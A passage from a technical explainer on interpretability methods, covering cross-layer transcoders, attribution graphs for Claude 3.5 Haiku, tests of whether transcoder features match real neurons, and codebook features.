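Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a single feature do the work of the whole chain. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

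$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function. The penalty levels off for large activations, so it pushes them to shrink much less than an L1 penalty does.

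In the Copenhagen example, the seven steps collapsed into features at layer 1. With 10 million features of each kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

All these decoders make CLTs large. For the same number of features, the decoder parameters in a CLT outnumber those in per-layer transcoders by a factor of about half the number of model layers, or roughly 13 for a 26-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features.

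Shortening the chain can also hide real steps in the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the CLT has replaced its mechanism with a simpler one.

### From a transcoder to a replacement model

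If we replace every MLP layer's output with the CLT's prediction and keep the attention layers, we get a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer language model and a CLT with 10 million features. The replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, since each layer receives an input altered by earlier errors, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

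The replacement model disagrees with the original model half the time, so it can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which adds the CLT's errors on that prompt back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors. With these changes, their corrected graphs match the original model's output exactly.

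This exact match on the original prompt would hold however bad the CLT was, because the local model adds whatever the features miss. Suppose an MLP layer's output along some direction is 5, and the features account for 4.2 of it. The local model adds the missing 0.8. If we weaken a feature so that the features account for only 3, the correction stays at 0.8 and the local model gives 3.8. The original layer might give something quite different, so we need to test what happens when something changes.

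### An attribution graph for one prompt

Researchers use the local replacement model to build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the candidate next tokens, and its edges are the direct contributions of one node to another. After pruning the graph, researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a CLT with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct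 path from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then changed the features' activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because random damage might have stopped the model from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had swapped in.

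The results for arithmetic are more mixed. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features that combine the last digits, 6 and 9, into a sum ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers.

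Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Intervening on these features affected the second line's final word only when the intervention was made at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

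These interventions are fairly blunt. Researchers usually change a group of features at once, often push the activations below zero, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answer.

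Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the mismatch grew over later layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

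### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The published cases are successes, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical prompt.

One reason for failure is the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues use a "replacement score" to measure how much of the influence from input to output runs entirely through features. CLT graphs scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The score can be far worse on unusual text. When they traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. They couldn't find the source of the refusal, which is discouraging for safety work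 because strange inputs are often the ones people most want to understand.

Frozen attention causes other failures. The model picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that responds to text following "(b)" and was active on the correct answer, but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

Graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To find this circuit, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

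### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these attribution graphs for smaller models with the open library *circuit-tracer*, which also displays the graphs and lets users change feature activations. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, it first supported per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later added support for Qwen3-4B and CLTs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released a separate library.

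Training a CLT has also become easier. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compressing the model's activations reduced the storage needed from about 20 terabytes to around 4. They report that their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explain about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8. They train on reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score because optimizing that score directly gave unstable results.

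### Images and cells

Transcoders need only an MLP layer's inputs and outputs, so they can work on models that don't process ordinary language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained them on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP represents an image as a set of patches plus one summary token, which it uses to produce the final answer. The table gives accuracy on two image datasets for the version of CLIP with larger patches.

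| MLP layers replaced | Tokens | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| All 12, by a CLT | Summary token only | 61.74% | 80.86% |
| Last 5, by a CLT | All | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| All 12, by a CLT | All | 51.12% | 68.90% |
| All 12, by per-layer transcoders | All | 53.89% | 70.10% |

Replacing only the summary token's MLP outputs is a mild test, because the patches still go through the original layers and the summary token can collect undamaged information from them. When the CLT replaced the patches' MLP outputs too, accuracy dropped by more than ten points, even though the CLT explains about 90% of the variance in the average layer. Per-layer transcoders did slightly better, so the CLT's advantage in language models doesn't carry over to this test. The drop was much smaller in a version of CLIP with smaller patches, where full replacement with the best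 CLT lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy by only 1.2 points.

An application to biology shows a larger loss. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied a language model that identifies a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. Replacing all its MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the layers altogether raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders capture much of what the layers compute, but the resulting model performs much worse than the original.

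Of 20 randomly chosen features, 7 responded consistently to a particular gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of gene names, such as a final "2", because the model splits names into tokens as if they were English words. For a cell from the lining of an artery, the circuit included features for VWF and two other genes that biologists associate with such cells. This match with known biology is encouraging, but the genes were in the prompt, and a match is weaker evidence than an intervention.

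Transcoders have also been tested outside language, most carefully in image generation. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied them to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps and processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams. Each transcoder received the current step as an input, because activations change a lot between steps. In graphs for 20 image features, the text stream's share of the total contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the prompt's cat features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never did.

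Mazur and colleagues also used graphs to correct a common mistake. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. The graph for an image feature that responds to red showed contributions from text features that associate stop signs with red. The researchers suppressed the red feature along with three of these text features. For comparison, they also tried three text features that are often active at the same time as the red feature and can be found without a graph. They tested eight prompts with 30 images each, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

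| Features suppressed | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-point lead in getting the color right isn't statistically significant. Its clearer benefit was destroying fewer objects, and almost all the damage it did came from one prompt. When the researchers asked for a blue strawberry, the intervention destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images, perhaps because the model recognizes strawberries partly by their red color.

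These graphs are also incomplete. For a typical image feature, other features accounted for 46% of its value and error nodes for 30%. The rest came from the model's inputs and from connections lost in pruning. For text features, other features accounted for 84%.

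## Are transcoder features the network's own units?

Like any replacement for a layer, a transcoder can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. When it happens, the transcoder's features describe its own computation instead of the network's.

### The same outputs from a different mechanism

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a toy model of the problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Using a layer that takes absolute values and training data with repeats, they constructed cases in which a transcoder computes the layer's output differently from the layer itself. They acknowledge that this difference is limited, because the transcoder has to predict the true result after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms forced to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably have to be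 the same algorithm.

A version with two numbers shows how repetition can cause trouble. Suppose a layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the natural description has four features, two for each number. Now suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and, very often, (1, 1). On (1, 1), two of the four natural features are active. A transcoder can manage with one active feature on every training input:

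$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 2x_2 - 3), \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(4x_2 - 2x_1 - 3), \quad z_3 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1),$$
$$z_4 = \text{ReLU}(-x_2), \quad z_5 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3), \quad \text{output} = (z_1 + z_3 + z_5,\; z_2 + z_4 + z_5).$$

| Input | In the training data? | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | $z_1$ |
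| (0, −1) | Yes | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | $z_4$ |
| (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | $z_5$ |
| (1, −1) | No | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | $z_1$, $z_4$ |

This transcoder makes no errors in training and is sparser than the faithful one, so its training loss is lower. But $z_5$ has memorized the common input, and nothing in the layer detects that input as a whole. The mistake appears only on inputs like (1, −1), which the training data didn't include.

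Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further from the network's own computation, because their features can write to several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model with true-or-false inputs that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. Suppose one layer computes "a and b", and the next computes "(a and b) and c". When all three inputs are true, a faithful description has two active features, one per step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$ to write both results at once, and $\text{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1)$ for the case where c is false. At most one feature is then active at a time. The outputs are all correct, but the explanation no longer includes the second step.

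### A language model with known units

It's hard to tell how often this happens in real language models, because nobody has a list of their true units to compare with. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose units they do know. Its MLP layers compute

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)),$$

so only the $K$ most active neurons at each position write anything to the residual stream. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. In the main version, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and $K$ is 8.

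Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 of these neurons to check whether people could interpret them. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
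| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Width helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons. The circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gives it. One of them activates when a character is hungry, and forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that passed the same 95% threshold, with a median size of 12.

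Sparsity costs some accuracy, which a wider layer can recover. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted the loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. They see this as a route to larger interpretable models. But those figures compare one sparse model with another. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had only an eighth as many neurons, so the full price of sparsity was considerably higher. Very wide and sparse layers also waste capacity. With 16,384 neurons and a $K$ of 8, almost 23% of the neurons practically never fired.

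### Do transcoders find the known neurons?

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, like the layer itself. They matched the vector that each true neuron writes to the residual stream with the most similar vector among the learned features. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random vectors would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error, and it still outperformed the SAE when the researchers changed $K$ or the sparsity method.

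This is good evidence that learning a layer's input–output mapping reveals more about its units than reconstructing its output does. The SAE did worse even though the layer's output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find.

The result is weaker in absolute terms. This transcoder had the same form as the layer, so it could have copied the layer exactly. It matched the layer's outputs to within 1% of their variance, but the average cosine similarity between its features and the layer's neurons was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. That average may combine near-perfect matches with complete misses, but either way the transcoder reproduced the layer's behavior much better than it recovered the layer's neurons. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder's features are the network's own units.

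### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to test how neurons become polysemantic. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192, and recorded each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total activity for a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's total.

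One dense neuron mixed four sparse neurons with unrelated roles. One promoted body parts after "own", another verbs after "they", a third words such as "again" after "together", and the fourth expressions of time after "upon". The weights of dense neurons also resembled weighted averages of the weights of the sparse neurons they mixed. The cosine similarity was around 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the neurons.

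This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts, but the experiment more or less forced the outcome, because the dense layer had to reproduce distinctions that a layer eight times as wide had already learned. A network trained from scratch can learn features that suit its size. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things. The two findings are compatible, but only Cammarata's concerns networks that were not trained to imitate a wider one.

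Results from the Sparse Transformer can't settle much about large models. Its neurons mostly track surface patterns in the text, characters' states and the conventions of simple stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size. Production models also lack the TopK step that makes the right answer known. The ranking of transcoders above SAEs seems likely to carry over to large models, since it held under several settings, but there is less reason to expect that of a figure like 0.709.

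### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined whether transcoder features match the neurons of ordinary models. They used 13 open transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The comparison takes some preparation, because each neuron in these models reads from its input $x$ in two ways. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are its "gate" and "up" vectors, its activation is

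$$a_i = \sigma(p_i \cdot x)\,(q_i \cdot x).$$

When $p_i \cdot x$ is large and positive, $\sigma$ hardly changes it, so $a_i$ is roughly $(p_i \cdot x)(q_i \cdot x)$. The direction that raises this product fastest is $(q_i \cdot x)\,p_i + (p_i \cdot x)\,q_i$. If the two factors are about equal in size, this direction points along $q_i + p_i$ when the activation is positive. When the activation is negative, it points along $q_i - p_i$, which moves the activation toward zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, each with its own input and output directions.

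A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's directions. These thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the closest of a layer's neurons. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster.

The table gives their share two thirds of the way through each model.

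| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

A minority of features thus accounts for most of the computation. All four transcoders have about 262,000 features, while the larger models have more neurons to copy, so the rising share of features that copy neurons within the Gemma family doesn't mean that larger models have tidier neurons.

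A neuron feature behaves much like its neuron with a higher threshold. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature typically fires about a third as often as the neuron, and the neuron's activation predicts very well when the feature will fire.

Some published findings about transcoder features also have counterparts in single neurons. Researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the position within a line of text and help the model decide when to break it. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clear ones followed the activity of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons. Ablating the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

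However, the share of neuron features depends heavily on the transcoder's training. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 63.8% of activations in Google's open transcoder, but only 19.6% in one of similar width that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves with TopK. A stricter matching threshold may explain some of this gap. So "over half" describes the popular open transcoders, not a fixed property of language models.

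### What the other features contribute

As with masks, one test is to retrain from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with pairs of transcoders and looked for features with a close match in the other run.

| Features in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Of those, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

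Making the transcoder about 32 times as wide only doubled the number of stable features, bringing it close to the number of neuron directions in the layer (20,480). At a million features, about 98% had no close match in the other run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to the network. The first row of the table supports this reasonably well, but the last row doesn't, because more than half of its stable features are not neuron features. They also found a substantial number of stable non-neuron features in transcoders trained with JumpReLU, which they have not yet characterized. These features are the best candidates for real structure that single neurons don't capture.

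A second test compares Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output changes when we nudge each input slightly. For a transcoder, it is the sum of one simple matrix per active feature,

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} d_i\, e_i^{T},$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector. The absolute-value example shows what this can detect. At (1, 1), the layer and its unfaithful transcoder have the same output. If we raise the first input to 1.1, the layer gives (1.1, 1), because it treats the two numbers separately. The transcoder gives (1.2, 1.2), because the only active feature writes to both outputs.

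Shabalin and Piotrowski compare two Jacobians by treating each as one long vector and computing the cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the full transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3. It was about the same using only the transcoder's neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the remaining features.

The low score for the remaining features is the informative result, because neuron features were likely to do well. An MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and a feature that copies an active neuron copies one of those terms. The full score of 0.3 is also low, but some mismatch is inevitable because a few dozen features can't reproduce the small contributions of thousands of weakly active neurons. The test also covers only tiny changes to the input, so a feature that fails it might still respond to a large change, such as a different word.

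The starting point of training explains part of the pattern. In the TopK transcoders, many features outside the neuron group stayed close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the neurons' directions instead, the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Very different sets of features can therefore reconstruct a layer equally well, so the loss alone doesn't determine which set a transcoder learns. The 92% isn't evidence that neurons are the right units, because the researchers started training from those directions.

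### Using the neurons directly

Given this overlap, a researcher might skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping the strongest 32 to 128 at each position and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this worked badly at first. They then multiplied the output by a trained matrix $W$:

$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{strongest } k} a_i w_i.$$

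With this correction, the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, and the same was true of the other models tested. Transcoders still predicted each layer's output more accurately. Adding a linear path from the layer's input narrowed that gap, and in some comparisons closed it, but did not improve the next-token predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture has no effect on the model's behavior.

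The comparison favors neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained $W$ partly to match the original model's predictions, the same measure they used to score the result, but gave the transcoders no such extra training. A transcoder with its own trained matrix might perform as well. The correction also changes the neurons slightly. Multiplying the sum by $W$ is the same as replacing each neuron's output vector $w_i$ with $Ww_i$, so the output vectors are no longer the network's own, although the activations still are.

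Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without replacing or retraining any part of it. They looked for the neurons that make the model prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and did the same for three harder sentence patterns. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set every other neuron to its average activation. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the full model's preference almost perfectly.

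Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are not neurons, and circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times as large. They had also estimated influence with integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using RelP, which freezes the network's nonlinear parts and needs only one backward pass. Their comparison did not include transcoders.

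They also repeated the Dallas–Texas–Austin study on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method found 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand. These fell into the same six groups that researchers had found with a cross-layer transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering any group except the one for the word "state" changed the top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

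A circuit of 100 neurons is small for a model with hundreds of thousands, but it isn't easy to read. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to recover over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. They name the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation, and are working on ways to group them automatically. Feature graphs have the same problem, so this is more an argument for better grouping than for transcoders.

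### Why neurons looked worse than they are

Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that his own project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He attributes the apparent improvement since then to better tools and newer models.

Cammarata thinks most remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots of its original feature during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might call these features unrelated. The neuron's training history can explain an offshoot, but not a feature that ended up on the neuron merely because there was room. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, though, and deciding what counts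 as a reasonable offshoot takes a lot of subjective judgment.

Looking at what a neuron adds to the output, as Shone and Dunlap do, can also make its role clearer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These questions have little in common, and the name John doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers.

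Neurons also have practical uses. In a second part of the same work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without training on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### Where learned features still have an advantage

The case for neurons is weakest in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no neuron features there, and their share didn't pass half until around the middle of the model. They suggest this may be because early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them doesn't help a transcoder much. They say transcoders may be worth using for these layers.

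Single neurons are also weak at detecting fine-grained concepts. On 113 classification tasks, the best neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature, on average, in all eight models compared. Transcoder features did better mostly on tasks that involved detecting pairs of words such as "social security", so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such pairs. The chosen neurons separated texts with the pair from texts without it almost perfectly. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the right pair in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The neurons had been detecting something correlated with the pair.

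The advantage depends on the type of transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder passed this check for only 2.6% of pairs, while a variant that learns features at several levels of detail passed for 21.7%. The advantage also may not last. Gemma 4 26B has a mixture-of-experts design, which splits each layer into many small networks and runs only a few of them on each token. It has far more neurons, and they passed for 20.1% of pairs.

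Weak activations are harder to assess. When Shabalin and Piotrowski took examples from the top of each neuron's range, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When they sampled from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that activates more weakly for related topics, such as other voyages and the steam engines of the period. But in a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and had no single neuron for the color. The transcoder, which mixed two to four neurons at a time, did produce features for red.

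How much this matters depends on whether weak activations have any effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and that short descriptions predict these strong activations best. But they averaged the effect of dropping the rest over text, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds that people wanted interpretability to anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. A weak activation that hardly affects the model's output on ordinary text might matter on a strange prompt, and an average loss would not reveal it.

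For late layers of dense models, the evidence favors starting with neurons. They need no training and introduce no reconstruction error, and most activations in the popular transcoders come from features that copy neurons. A transcoder is worth adding where it finds a feature that neurons lack, provided that the feature reappears when the transcoder is retrained with a different seed and that changing it in the original model has the expected effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski have not yet shown this for the features for word pairs and for red, and say they are unsure how far the original model represents either.

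## Codebook features: forcing a network through a small set of discrete codes

Codebook features require retraining a network to work with a chosen kind of unit, whereas researchers who train transcoders or pick out neurons look for units that describe a finished network. Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors called codes, after some of a network's components. Each of these components can then pass on only a sum of a few codes. Later layers receive nothing else from that component, so whether the network uses the codes is not in doubt in the way it is for transcoder features.

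### From an activation to a sum of codes

Codebooks rely on vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Engineers first used it to compress data, because an entry's number takes up much less space than the vector. In machine learning, the best-known example is the VQ-VAE, a kind of autoencoder. As *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) explains, its encoder turns the input into vectors, a quantizer replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the result. Tamkin and colleagues put the quantizer inside an ordinary language model and let it choose several entries at once.

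Given an activation vector $a$ and codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$, a codebook works as follows.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, $\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lvert a \rvert \lvert c_i \rvert}$.
2. Keep the $k$ codes with the highest similarity. Call this set $S$.
3. Discard $a$ and pass on $\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$.

Take a codebook with three codes in two dimensions.

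| Activation | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0, 1) | Similarity to (0.6, 0.8) | Output, k = 1 | Output, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) |

With k = 1, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). All three point in the same direction, but the first activation is ten times as long as the second. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the output always has the code's length, so later layers get no information about how strong the activation was. Some information about direction is lost too, because (4, 3) also becomes (0.6, 0.8). A second code separates (3, 4) from (4, 3) but not from (0.3, 0.4). Every chosen code also counts in full, however well it matches the activation.

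In a transformer, each attention head has its own codebook, just before the projection that writes the head's output to the residual stream. Each MLP layer has a single codebook between its output and the stream. The stream still adds up contributions. A codebook normally has 10,000 codes. The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues trained has 24 layers of 16 heads, with 64 numbers per head. Codebooks of that size on every head add about 246 million parameters to the model's original 410 million.

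One codebook can transmit at most $\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$ bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ codes from $C$. For 10,000 codes, this is 14 bits at k = 1, 91 at k = 8 and 804 at k = 100. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up 16,384 bits at the usual 16-bit precision and 4,096 at a coarse 4-bit precision. Tamkin and colleagues therefore describe codebooks as tight bottlenecks. But a layer with 16 heads has 16 codebooks, which together can transmit about 1,460 bits at k = 8 and about 8,900 at k = 64. The k = 64 figure is more than the vector takes up at 4-bit precision.

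### Training through a choice

Tamkin and colleagues add codebooks to a pretrained model because that is cheaper than training from scratch. They then fine-tune the codes and all the model's own weights together, using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \text{MSE}\big(\hat{a},\, \text{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

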